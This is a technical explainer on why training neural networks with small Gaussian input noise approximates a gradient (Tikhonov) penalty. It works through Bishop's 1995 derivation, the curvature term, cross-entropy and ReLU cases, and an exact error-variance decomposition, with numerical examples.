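# Training with input noise as Tikhonov regularization in nonlinear networks

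## Input noise, smoothness penalties and two kinds of robustness

Input-noise training adds a small random vector to every input of a neural network during training, and draws a new vector each time an input is reused. The noise is usually Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, and many papers call the method Gaussian data augmentation. Its original purpose was to improve accuracy on new data, and experiments by Sietsma and Dow (1991) showed that it could. Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) explained this by showing that small noise has nearly the same effect as a penalty on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. Such penalties are named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov.

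Training with input noise encourages a network to have small derivatives, so its output changes little when its input changes slightly. This makes the network more robust to random disturbances, but it helps much less against small disturbances chosen to cause an error.

### Loss, overfitting and regularizers

A neural network is a function f with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel brightnesses of an image, and returns one or more numbers. The simplest case is the linear model f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with one weight per input coordinate. A nonlinear network computes many such sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function between the layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

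A loss measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the correct answer y. When the network predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the squared error (f(x) − y)², and training adjusts the weights to lower its average over the training examples. Many papers, including Bishop's, put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error to simplify the derivatives, which halves every penalty below and changes nothing else.

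The goal of training is to predict well on new data, not just to reach low loss on the training examples. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) illustrates the problem with curve fitting. Suppose the data come from a smooth curve plus measurement error. A polynomial with too few coefficients cannot follow the curve, while one with too many begins to fit the measurement errors and so represents the curve badly, which is called overfitting. For any ten points with distinct x values, a polynomial of degree at most nine passes through all of them exactly, but it may swing far from the curve between them.

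One remedy is a smaller model. Another keeps the flexible model and adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes

E + λΩ(f)

where E is the average loss, Ω(f) is the penalty or regularizer, and λ sets its strength. Input noise looks like a different remedy altogether, since it leaves both the model and the loss alone and alters the data. Bishop gives the intuition that noise smears out each data point and so makes it hard for the network to fit any single point precisely. The equivalence result turns this remedy into a case of the penalty method.

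### Derivatives, and penalties on them

Four objects from calculus recur throughout, and a single function will do to illustrate them: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂.

The gradient ∇f is the list of first derivatives, one for each input coordinate. For f, it is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁), which equals (8, 3) at the point (1, 2), so raising x₁ by 0.01 there raises f by about 0.08. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. If the example had a second output x₁ − x₂, its Jacobian at (1, 2) would have the rows (8, 3) and (1, −1). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a single output, and it describes how the function bends. For f, its rows are (2, 3) and (3, 0). The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, here 2 + 0 = 2.

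The Laplacian enters through the average of ξᵀHξ, where H is a Hessian and ξ is a random vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². This average is σ² times the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the Laplacian. The off-diagonal entries contribute nothing because they multiply products of two independent coordinates, and those average to zero.

Tikhonov regularization puts squared derivatives into the penalty. For a function of one variable on an interval, the general form is

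Ω(f) = Σᵣ ∫ hᵣ(x) (dʳf/dxʳ)² dx

where r runs from 0 up to some highest order R and the functions hᵣ, none of them negative, fix how much each order of derivative counts and where. Keeping only r = 1 with h₁ = 1 penalizes slope. Keeping only r = 2 penalizes bending, so any straight line costs nothing.

When the model is linear, the slope penalty reduces to ridge regression. The derivative of f(x) = w·x with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every x, so the sum of squared derivatives is ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_d². Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression to statistics in 1970 to stabilize estimates when the input variables are strongly correlated. Neural-network researchers call the same penalty weight decay when they apply it to all the weights of a network, but there it no longer penalizes slope. In the two-layer model f(x) = v·u·x, where u and v are single numbers, the settings u = v = 1 and u = 10,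 v = 0.1 both give a slope of 1, but the sum of squared weights is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. Input noise affects the training loss equally in both settings because its effect depends only on the function the network computes.

### The linear case, exactly

For a linear model, training with input noise is exactly equivalent to ridge regression. Khapra derives this in a few lines in *Adding Noise to the inputs*, a set of lecture slides from IIT Madras.

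Add noise ξ to the input of f(x) = w·x. The output becomes w·x + w·ξ. Write e = w·x − y for the error without noise; the squared error with noise is then

(e + w·ξ)² = e² + 2e(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes, because ξ has mean zero and does not depend on e. The last term is a double sum of wᵢwⱼξᵢξⱼ, in which every product with i ≠ j averages to zero and every product with i = j averages to σ²wᵢ². What remains is

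average of (f(x + ξ) − y)² = (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4), noise adds exactly 0.25 to the expected squared error at every training example when σ = 0.1, and exactly 2,500 when σ = 10. The argument holds for any σ and any noise distribution with zero mean, equal variances and no correlation between coordinates. If the model has a constant term b, Bishop notes that b does not appear in the penalty, since shifting the input does not change it.

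The identity also shows that noise mainly shrinks the weights along directions in which the data vary little compared with the noise. Bishop derives the shrinkage for weight decay on any quadratic error by rotating the axes of weight space to line up with the principal directions of the error surface. Along each direction, the penalty multiplies the unpenalized solution by a/(a + λ), where a is the curvature of the error in that direction. For a linear model under input noise, λ is σ² and a is the mean square of the training inputs along the direction. If σ² = 0.1 and the inputs have a mean square of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the first component of the weight vector keeps about 98 percent of its size and the second about 9 percent. The sum of the two factors, here about 1.07 out of 2, is what Bishop calls the effective number of parameters.

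The analysis above averages over the noise, but a real training run uses finitely many noise vectors. With a few fixed noisy copies of each example, the cross terms do not cancel exactly, so the penalty is somewhat random. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied this in a random feature model, a network whose first layer stays at random values while training adjusts only the last. They found that Gaussian input noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise draws tends to infinity. Their analysis relies on a conjecture about such models, which their simulations support even at moderate sizes.

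### Why a nonlinear network needs more work

The linear proof relies on the noise passing through the model unchanged, as a separate term w·ξ. Once the function bends, that separation fails. The smallest example is f(x) = x² with a single input. For Gaussian noise the average can still be worked out by hand:

average of ((x + ξ)² − y)² = (x² − y)² + σ²(2x)² + 2σ²(x² − y) + 3σ⁴

Like the ridge penalty, the term σ²(2x)² is σ² times the squared derivative, but its size depends on x. A nonlinear network's slope varies with the input, so the penalty depends on the data as well as the weights.

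The next term has no counterpart in the linear case. It is σ² times the second derivative of f (which is 2) times the prediction error x² − y, so it is negative when the prediction is too low. At x = 0 with y = 1, the loss is 1 without noise, and noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the expected loss to about 0.69. Because the term can reduce the loss for a wrong prediction, it is awkward to use as a penalty. Bishop's paper is largely about why it drops out for small noise.

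The last term for x², 3σ⁴, is negligible when σ is small and dominates when σ is large. It depends on the shape of the noise, since the 3 comes from the fourth moment of the Gaussian. The expansion for a general network can have infinitely many terms, so the standard approach is to approximate the function near each training example by its value, slope and curvature, and discard the rest. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) shows that, to second order, noise adds σ²/2 times the Laplacian of the loss. Expanding that Laplacian gives both the gradient penalty and the curvature term. The accuracy of the approximation depends on σ and on how sharply the network bends within the distance that noise typically moves an input.

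### Average-case and worst-case robustness

So far the output has been a single number. A classifier instead has one output score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation, a vector δ added to the input, changes the prediction only if it changes which score is highest.

Average-case robustness is how often the prediction stays correct when δ is random. For Gaussian noise, it is the probability, over draws of ξ, that the classifier labels x + ξ correctly. Worst-case robustness, or adversarial robustness, is whether the prediction stays correct for every δ of length at most ε. If someone alters an input by a δ within this limit that makes the prediction wrong, the altered input is an adversarial example. For image classifiers, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice.

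A classifier can have high average-case robustness at an input and no worst-case robustness there. Suppose it correctly labels 9,999 of every 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph. A tester who tries a hundred copies will most likely find no error. But if any of the misclassified region lies within ε of the photograph, the classifier is not robust in the worst case, and an attacker with access to the network can follow the gradient of the loss towards that region instead of sampling at random.

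"Average" here means averaged over perturbations, not over data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures adversarial robustness by finding the shortest perturbation that flips the label of each input and averaging those lengths over all inputs. This is still a worst-case measure because it uses the shortest perturbation for each input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) places random-noise and adversarial robustness on one scale. It restricts the perturbation to a random subspace of dimension m and takes the shortest label-changing vector inside it. When m = 1, the perturbation can only move along a random line, which is the random-noise case. When m = d, the subspace is the whole input space and the perturbation is fully adversarial.

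*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise between robustness to some perturbations and robustness to all of them, in which a classifier must be correct under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations, for a tolerance ρ that the user picks. It argues that a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs chosen within radius ε to maximize the loss. Ignoring these perturbations is reasonable for sensor noise, which seldom produces them, but not when an attacker is searching for them.

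Training with input noise averages over random perturbations, so it targets average-case robustness. It does not stop adversarial examples, although the derivative penalty would seem to help in the worst case too. A small step δ changes a smooth output by about ∇f·δ, which is at most ‖∇f‖‖δ‖, so shrinking the gradient lowers this bound for every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. The inequality is correct, so the explanation must lie in what it leaves open: how much noise of a given σ shrinks the gradient, compared with what an attacker of radius ε can exploit, and whether the gradient at a training example still describes the network a distance ε away.

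## How small input noise turns into a gradient and curvature penalty

Input noise adds a penalty to the loss, and the size of that penalty determines how much the noise shrinks the network's gradient. A Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near an input by its value, slope and curvature, gives the size of the penalty. For squared error, the penalty is the sum of a gradient term and a curvature term. Bishop shows that training can ignore the curvature term when the noise is small.

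### Averaging the loss over the noise

Fix the network's weights and one training example (x, y). Write L(x) for the loss as a function of the input alone, with the target y held at its original value. Then

L(x + ξ) = L(x) + ∇L·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ + terms of third and higher order in ξ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is its Hessian. Now average over the noise, one term at a time. L(x) does not involve ξ, so it stays as it is. The term ∇L·ξ averages to zero because ξ has mean zero. The average of ξᵀHξ is σ² times the Laplacian. What remains is

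average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) ΔL(x)

The Laplacian is large and positive when x lies at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss. Overfitting can produce such dips, since a network whose output bends sharply to fit one training target may have low loss at that point and high loss all around it.

As in the linear case, the penalty depends only on the noise's mean, variance and lack of correlation, so uniform noise of variance σ² gives the same penalty as Gaussian noise. For Gaussian noise, the third-order terms average to zero by symmetry, and the next contribution is (σ⁴/8) Δ(ΔL), the Laplacian applied twice. The result holds for any loss smooth enough to expand, as Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*.

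### The two terms for squared error

Take half the squared error, L = ½(f(x) − y)², and write e = f(x) − y for the prediction error. Differentiating once with respect to xᵢ gives e ∂f/∂xᵢ. Differentiating again gives (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + e ∂²f/∂xᵢ². Summing over the coordinates gives ΔL = ‖∇f‖² + eΔf, and therefore

average of ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ ½(f(x) − y)² + (σ²/2) [ ‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y) Δf(x) ]

The first term in the bracket is the gradient penalty and the second is the curvature term. If the network has several outputs, their losses add, so ‖∇f‖² becomes the sum of all squared Jacobian entries and each output contributes its error times its Laplacian. For a linear model, Δf and all higher derivatives are zero, so we recover the exact ridge result.

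Bishop expands the network instead of the loss. The noisy error is approximately e + ∇f·ξ + ½ξᵀH_fξ, where H_f is the Hessian of f. Squaring this produces (∇f·ξ)², which averages to σ²‖∇f‖², and the cross product 2 · e · ½ξᵀH_fξ, which averages to σ²eΔf. Halving both and adding them gives (σ²/2)[‖∇f‖² + eΔf], with the same bracket as before.

In Bishop's printed formula, the curvature term has an extra factor of ½ inside the bracket. Direct expansion gives a coefficient of 1, which matches Rifai and colleagues and Bishop's cross-entropy formula later in the same paper. The slip does not affect his conclusion, because the curvature term vanishes in his argument whatever its coefficient.

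The gradient and curvature terms are both of order σ², so a derivation that keeps one must also keep the other unless there is a reason to drop it. The curvature term is easy to lose by accident. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) replace the network with its first-order approximation before squaring, which leaves only the gradient penalty. They put the second-order version in an appendix. Their first-order derivation gives the right final form but doesn't explain why the curvature term can be ignored.

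Early work had trouble with this calculation. After Sietsma and Dow's experiments of 1991, several authors tried to explain why noise helps. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, observed that noise effectively blurs the target function, and that for many kinds of noise this is approximately a smoothing penalty. Matsuoka (1992), in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning*, argued mathematically that noise reduces the network's sensitivity to its inputs. In Chandran and Matsuoka (1994), *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation*, Chandran objected to an assumption in the formula for sensitivity, and Matsuoka accepted the objection. Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, corrected Matsuoka's calculations and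 conclusions. Bishop, in a footnote, attributes the problem to an inconsistent Taylor expansion that treated the second-order terms incorrectly.

Bishop credits the full two-term formula to Webb's *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks* (1994). Webb studied a different problem, where the training data are clean but the network receives noisy inputs in use. He found that, for small noise, adding a specific regularization term to the training error improves generalization, and he illustrated this by locating a point source from an array of receivers behind a lens. Bishop's contribution was to reduce the formula to first derivatives.

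### A worked example

We can check the formula against an exact answer using f(x) = x². At x = 1 with a target of 0.9, the prediction is 1, so the error is 0.1, and the first and second derivatives of f are both 2. The expected half squared error then splits as follows.

| Part of the expected loss | Formula | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without noise | ½(0.1)² | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Gradient penalty | (σ²/2) · 2² | 0.020 | 2 |
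| Curvature term | (σ²/2) · 0.1 · 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Remainder | 1.5σ⁴ | 0.00015 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 0.02615 | 3.605 |

The total is exact because the derivatives of x² beyond the second are zero and the expansion of the loss stops at fourth order. It also confirms the coefficient of the curvature term, because with Bishop's extra ½ the parts for σ = 0.1 would add up to 0.02565 instead.

At σ = 0.1 the remainder is under 1 percent of the total, so the second-order formula describes the effect of the noise well. Raising σ tenfold multiplies the two penalty terms by 100 and the remainder by 10,000. At σ = 1 the formula accounts for only 2.105 of the total of 3.605. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) also gives an exact description of the average for Gaussian noise, based on the mathematics of heat flow.

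### Why the curvature term is awkward

Unlike the gradient penalty, the curvature term is negative whenever the prediction is too low where the function curves upwards, or too high where it curves downwards. An algorithm that minimized the two-term formula directly could therefore lower its objective by adding curvature.

A case with one adjustable number shows how far this can go. Suppose the only training example is x = 0 with target 1, and the model is f(x) = ax². Whatever a is, the prediction at 0 is 0 and the slope is 0, so the model cannot fit the target and pays no gradient penalty. Its second derivative is 2a. The two-term formula gives ½ − aσ² for the expected loss, which falls without limit as a grows. The exact value is

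½ − aσ² + 1.5a²σ⁴

The exact expected loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Its lowest value is 1/3, at a = 1/(3σ²). With σ = 0.1 and a = 100, the exact expected loss is 1, but the formula gives −0.5.

The danger therefore comes from the truncated formula. The objective for training with actual noise is bounded below by zero, because the higher-order terms rise as the curvature grows, but replacing the noise with the formula removes that bound. Rifai and colleagues warn that if the predictions overshoot or undershoot on average, the curvature term may encourage very large curvature and lead gradient descent to a poor solution. The curvature term also adds computation, since its gradient with respect to the weights involves third derivatives of the network.

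### Bishop's argument for dropping it

Bishop considers data in which the same input can occur with different targets, because of measurement error or because the input does not fully determine the answer. Write m(x) for the mean target at x. Averaged over the targets at x, the half squared error is

½(f(x) − m(x))² + ½ (variance of the targets at x)

The network does not affect the variance, so without noise the best function is f(x) = m(x). When the targets are 0 or 1 according to class, m(x) is the probability of class 1 given x.

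Input noise changes the objective by an amount proportional to σ², so the new minimizer f(x) differs from the old minimizer m(x) by an amount of the same order. This gives f(x) = m(x) + O(σ²), where O(σ²) is a term that shrinks at least as fast as σ² when σ goes to zero.

Now average the curvature term over the targets. The Laplacian Δf does not depend on y, so the average of (f − y)Δf is (f − m)Δf. At the minimum, f − m is of order σ², and the bracket already has a factor of σ²/2 in front of it. The product is of order σ⁴, the same order as the terms that the expansion has already discarded. Only the gradient penalty survives, and training with small noise amounts to minimizing the average over the data of

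½(f(x) − y)² + (σ²/2) ‖∇f(x)‖²

The curvature term can vanish even when individual errors are large. Suppose half the targets at some x are 0.5 and half are 1.5, and the network predicts 1. The errors are 0.5 and −0.5, so the curvature contributions are 0.5Δf and −0.5Δf, which cancel however large Δf is. Bishop notes in his textbook from the same year, *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, that the same reasoning justifies a common approximation to the second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, which also drops terms multiplied by the prediction errors.

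Bishop then says that the two-term objective and the gradient-penalty objective have the same minimizing function. This is true in the limit of small σ, but the first corrections to the two minimizers can differ. The curvature term is zero at f = m, but its rate of change as f varies is not, and that rate helps determine where the minimum lies.

The difference is easy to calculate for a sine wave. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over whole cycles, the targets are exactly sin x, and the model is f(x) = a sin x with a single weight a. Without input noise, the best weight is 1.

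Under Gaussian input noise, the average loss is ¼(a² − 2a·exp(−σ²/2) + 1), and the best weight is exp(−σ²/2), or about 1 − σ²/2. With the gradient penalty alone, the objective is ¼(a − 1)² + ¼σ²a², and the best weight is 1/(1 + σ²), or about 1 − σ². Including the curvature term changes the best weight to 1 − σ²/2, which matches the result for real noise to order σ². For σ = 0.3, the best weight is 0.956 with real noise, 0.917 with the gradient penalty alone, and 0.955 with both terms.

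The gradient penalty thus smooths the sine about twice as strongly as the noise it replaces. Halving the penalty would correct this but make it too weak in the linear example, where the original strength is exactly right. The equivalence shows what small noise penalizes and the order of magnitude of the effect, but a practitioner may still have to tune the penalty's strength to match the effect of a given σ closely.

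### What the argument assumes, and three ways to train

The argument requires plentiful data as well as small noise, because it replaces individual targets by their mean at each input. The model must also be flexible enough to represent that mean. The model ax² in the example above is not, since it predicts 0 at x = 0, where the mean target is 1. Its error does not shrink with σ, so the curvature term remains of order σ². The analysis is not specific to neural networks, as Bishop remarks, but their flexibility makes them good candidates for it.

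The argument also applies only at the minimum. Earlier in training, the errors are large and the curvature term has an effect. Rifai and colleagues think that training can drive the term close to zero in ordinary supervised problems, which have few outputs. They think this is less likely for networks trained to reproduce their whole input, because the error often stays well above zero.

With finite data, the penalty applies only at the training inputs, whereas conventional regularization, as Reed and Marks point out, usually aims for smoothness at every x. They trained a network with 671 weights on 31 points. After long training without noise, it learned a very contorted boundary between two classes. Trained for as long from the same starting weights, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1, it learned a much smoother one. The smoothing appeared here even though the data were too sparse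 for Bishop's averaging step, but one network on a two-dimensional problem doesn't show that this happens in general.

Bishop lists three procedures that are equivalent when σ² is small. The first trains on noisy inputs. The second trains on clean inputs with the gradient penalty added to the loss. The third trains on clean inputs without the penalty, then corrects the weights once.

The correction comes from another Taylor expansion, this time in the weights. Let w* be the weights that minimize the unpenalized error E, and let Ω be half the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training inputs. At the minimum of E + σ²Ω, the derivative with respect to the weights is zero. Near w* that derivative is approximately AΔw + σ²∇Ω, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to the weights and ∇Ω is the gradient of Ω with respect to the weights. Solving for the change in weights gives

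Δw = −σ² A⁻¹ ∇Ω

For a linear model with one input, A is the mean square of the training inputs and ∇Ω is the weight itself. If the mean square is 4 and σ² = 0.1, the formula shrinks the weight by 2.5 percent, against 2.4 percent for the exact solution. If the mean square is 0.01 with the same noise, the formula subtracts 10 times the weight, while the exact solution shrinks it by 91 percent. The noise therefore has to be small compared with the spread of the data in every direction that matters to the fit, or the correction can be useless. Dropping the curvature term matters in practice because the correction would otherwise involve third derivatives of the network.

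Rifai and colleagues compared training with input noise to penalizing the Jacobian on images of handwritten digits. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 such images, their plain network misclassified 1.82 percent of the test images. Training with input noise reduced this to 1.33 percent, and penalizing the Jacobian reduced it to 1.31 percent. On USPS, a smaller set, both methods reduced the error from 5.74 to 4.85 percent. The equivalence predicts nearly equal error rates like these, but two networks can have the same error rate and still compute different functions.

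### Cross-entropy

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Noise still adds (σ²/2)ΔL, and only the Laplacian ΔL has to be recalculated for this loss.

With two classes, let the network output a probability p(x) that y = 1. The loss is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and differentiating twice with respect to the input gives

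ΔL = [ y/p² + (1 − y)/(1 − p)² ] ‖∇p‖² + [ (p − y)/(p(1 − p)) ] Δp

Bishop's argument carries over. At the minimum, p equals the mean target up to order σ², so averaging over the targets amounts to replacing y by p. The second bracket vanishes and the first becomes 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The penalty is

(σ²/2) ‖∇p‖² / (p(1 − p))

The weight 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99, which might suggest that noise penalizes confident predictions most. The opposite is usually the case. A network normally computes p by passing an unbounded score a, the logit, through the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The sigmoid is flat where p is close to 0 or 1, and the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇a. In terms of the logit the penalty is therefore

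(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖∇a‖²

For the same logit gradient, this is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

With K classes, the network outputs K logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry pⱼp_k in row j and column k. Bishop sets the softmax case as an exercise in his textbook. If J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, and Tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, then

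ΔL = Tr( Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J ) + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) Δz_k

The sum on the right is the curvature term, and it vanishes by the same argument as before. The trace does not depend on the label. It is the sum, over input coordinates, of the variance of the K logits' slopes along that coordinate, with class k weighted by p_k.

Suppose there is one input coordinate, the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the logits have slopes 2, −1 and 0. The weighted mean slope is 1.2 and the weighted mean square is 3, so the variance is 3 − 1.44 = 1.56. At σ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0078. If the probabilities were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the slopes stayed the same, the variance would drop to about 0.13. If all three logits had the same slope, the penalty would be zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

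Neither version has the standard Tikhonov form, which multiplies the squared derivative by a function h(x) fixed in advance. For squared error, h is the density of the inputs, which does not depend on the network. For cross-entropy, the weight also contains p, so it changes as the network learns. Doubling the function quadruples a standard Tikhonov penalty but can lower this one. At a logit of 2 with slope 1, p(1 − p)‖∇a‖² is 0.105. Doubling the logit everywhere gives a logit of 4 with slope 2, and the value falls to 0.071. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming flatter.

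The case for dropping the curvature term is also weaker when the network is confident. Bishop's argument assumes that p − m is small compared with p(1 − p), which is reasonable when the classes overlap and the mean target m is well away from 0 and 1. In many image data sets, though, each input has one certain label, so m is 0 or 1. For an example with y = 1 and p = 0.99, the gradient penalty has weight p(1 − p) = 0.0099 and the curvature term has weight p − y = −0.01. Both weights shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1, so the curvature term does not become negligible beside the gradient penalty.

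## Where the small-noise approximation fails, and what holds exactly

Bishop's reduction of input noise to a gradient penalty assumes plentiful data, a flexible network and small noise. Practical training often violates these assumptions. The curvature term then does not vanish, the higher-order terms can dominate, and a network with kinks can respond strongly to noise even where all its derivatives are zero. An exact decomposition of the expected squared error and a formula for the function that minimizes that error on a finite data set both hold at any noise level.

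### Errors that do not average out

Bishop drops the curvature term, (f − y)Δf, because errors from different targets at the same input cancel. A finite data set usually contains each input only once, so any cancellation must come from errors at other inputs where Δf is similar. If the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the network has not fitted them, the term's average over n examples is typically about s/√n times the size of Δf. With s = 0.5 and Laplacians of size 4, that is about 0.02 for 10,000 examples and 0.2 for 100.

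A trained network has adapted to its targets, however, so the leftover terms (f − y)Δf tend to have the same sign. If one target lies far above its neighbours and the network bends only part of the way towards it, f has a peak there that is still below the target. Both f − y and Δf are then negative, so their product is positive, and more examples of this kind add to the curvature term instead of cancelling it.

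Systematic underfitting does the same. Take the model f(x) = a sin x again, with targets sin x. If a is between 0 and 1, the model is too low at every peak and too high at every trough, so the curvature term is positive at both. Averaged over the inputs, this term is (1 − a)/a times as large as the gradient penalty. The ratio is 1/9 at a = 0.9 and 1 at a = 0.5, a value that strong weight decay or early stopping might produce.

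An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, derived the training objectives for several kinds of noise and concluded that the input-noise penalties are related to the usual regularizers but distinct from them. The surviving curvature term is one difference. An also considered noise added to the network's output. For squared error, zero-mean noise in the target adds only its own variance to the expected loss, which does not depend on the weights and so cannot improve generalization. In An's simulations, input noise helped on a regression problem and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only on the classification problem.

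Recent derivations often remove the curvature term in a different way. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that the network fits the training data, so f(x) ≈ y and the term vanishes at every example. This is a stronger assumption than Bishop's, which requires only that the average error at each input be zero. Large networks can often fit their training data exactly, but when the targets contain measurement errors, an exact fit reproduces them, which is the overfitting that noise is supposed to prevent. Noise also pulls the network away from an exact fit when training inputs with different targets lie within a few σ of each other.

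### Larger noise

Rifai and colleagues carried the expansion to fourth order to find out how strongly input noise penalizes the Hessian. For half the squared error and Gaussian noise, the next contribution after the gradient and curvature terms is

(σ⁴/8) [ 2‖H_f‖² + (Δf)² + 4∇f·∇(Δf) + (f − y)Δ(Δf) ]

where ‖H_f‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the network's Hessian. The first two parts are never negative and grow with the square of the curvature. In the earlier model f(x) = ax², they supply the term 1.5a²σ⁴ that keeps the exact loss above zero. The last two parts can have either sign, and the final one again contains the prediction error.

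Rifai and colleagues give a smaller coefficient for the Hessian penalty because they take the average of ξᵢ⁴ to be σ⁴, instead of the Gaussian value 3σ⁴, and leave out the products of two different noise coordinates. For f(x) = x² and the full squared error, their coefficient gives a Hessian penalty of σ⁴, while the exact value is 3σ⁴.

The omitted products matter most in high dimensions, where noise that is small in each coordinate can still be too large for the second-order formula. If the network has curvature c along each of d coordinates and its mixed second derivatives are zero, ‖H_f‖² is dc² and (Δf)² is d²c². A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. With c = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the (Δf)² part adds about 0.29 to the expected loss. For a single coordinate with the same curvature, the (Δf)² and ‖H_f‖² parts together add less than a millionth.

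Input noise penalizes the Hessian only at order σ⁴, so Rifai and colleagues proposed a stronger method. They add a Jacobian penalty of strength λ to the loss and compute the Jacobian at a noisy copy of the input. Expanding that penalty to second order gives a Hessian penalty proportional to λσ², which the user can control separately through λ. Combining noise with the Jacobian penalty reduced test error to 1.19 percent on MNIST and 4.6 percent on USPS, lower than either method alone.

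### Networks with kinks

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x). A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of the input space and has kinks where the regions meet. Its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. A Taylor expansion at a typical training point therefore adds only the gradient penalty to the loss, but noise can move the input across a kink into a region with a different slope.

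When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x = 0, the output of max(0, x) is zero half the time and positive half the time. Its average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ, and its variance is (½ − 1/(2π))σ², or about 0.341σ². A linear approximation at the kink cannot give both figures, because its average output is zero for any slope. Its variance would be zero with a slope of 0 and σ² with a slope of 1.

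The average shifts in proportion to σ, while a smooth function's average shifts only in proportion to σ². If the target at x = 0 is 1, the expected half squared error is ½ − 0.399σ + σ²/4, or about 0.463 at σ = 0.1. For small σ, the kink affects the error much more than any gradient penalty does.

The shift fades quickly away from the kink. The average output is 0.083σ at x = −σ and 0.0004σ at x = −3σ. When the inputs are spread evenly, only a fraction proportional to σ lies close enough to the kink to be affected, and each of those outputs shifts by an amount proportional to σ. The shift averaged over all inputs is therefore of order σ², as it would be for a smooth bend with the same total change in slope. This makes the average effect in a ReLU network much like that in a smooth one when there is enough data, but with little data it depends on where the kinks fall relative to the training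 points.

The function f(x) = 100 · max(0, |x| − 0.01), which two ReLU units can represent, shows that the discrepancy can be large. It is zero within 0.01 of the origin and rises steeply outside that interval. For a training example at x = 0 with target 0, the loss and all its derivatives with respect to the input are zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order gives no penalty. Under Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.1, the expected half squared error is about 42.5.

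A gradient penalty computed only at the training inputs would not penalize this function, but training with noise would. Rifai and colleagues likewise note that penalizing the Jacobian at x guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from x. In their experiments, however, input noise improved the accuracy of ReLU networks less than the Jacobian penalty alone did.

### An exact split into error and variance

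Squared error has an exact description that needs no expansion. Let f_σ(x) be the noise-averaged network, the mean of f(x + ξ) over the noise. The noisy error is the sum of f_σ(x) − y, which does not depend on the noise, and f(x + ξ) − f_σ(x), which averages to zero. When we square the sum and average, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

average of ½(f(x + ξ) − y)² = ½(f_σ(x) − y)² + ½ Var f(x + ξ)

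where Var is the variance over the noise. The identity holds for every σ, for networks with kinks, and for any noise that gives the output a finite variance. We can check it on f(x) = x² at x = 1, with target 0.9 and σ = 1. The noise-averaged output is 2 and the variance is 6, so the total is ½(1.21 + 6) = 3.605, the same as the exact value found earlier by expansion.

The split also gives the two small-noise terms. For small σ, the variance is about σ²‖∇f‖², which is the gradient penalty. The noise-averaged output f_σ is about f + (σ²/2)Δf, and the resulting change in squared error is the curvature term. This term arises because training compares the target with f_σ, while the user later runs f on clean inputs, so it is not a smoothness penalty. A user who also averages over noise at prediction time, much as a smoothed classifier does, runs f_σ itself and removes this mismatch.

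The two parts of the split can push the weights in opposite directions. In the sine example, noise shrinks the output wave by a factor of exp(−σ²/2), so the error of f_σ alone is lowest at a weight above 1, which is 1.046 when σ = 0.3. The variance term lowers this to 0.956, the optimum for real noise. The gradient penalty without the curvature term has no upward push, so it smooths the sine too much.

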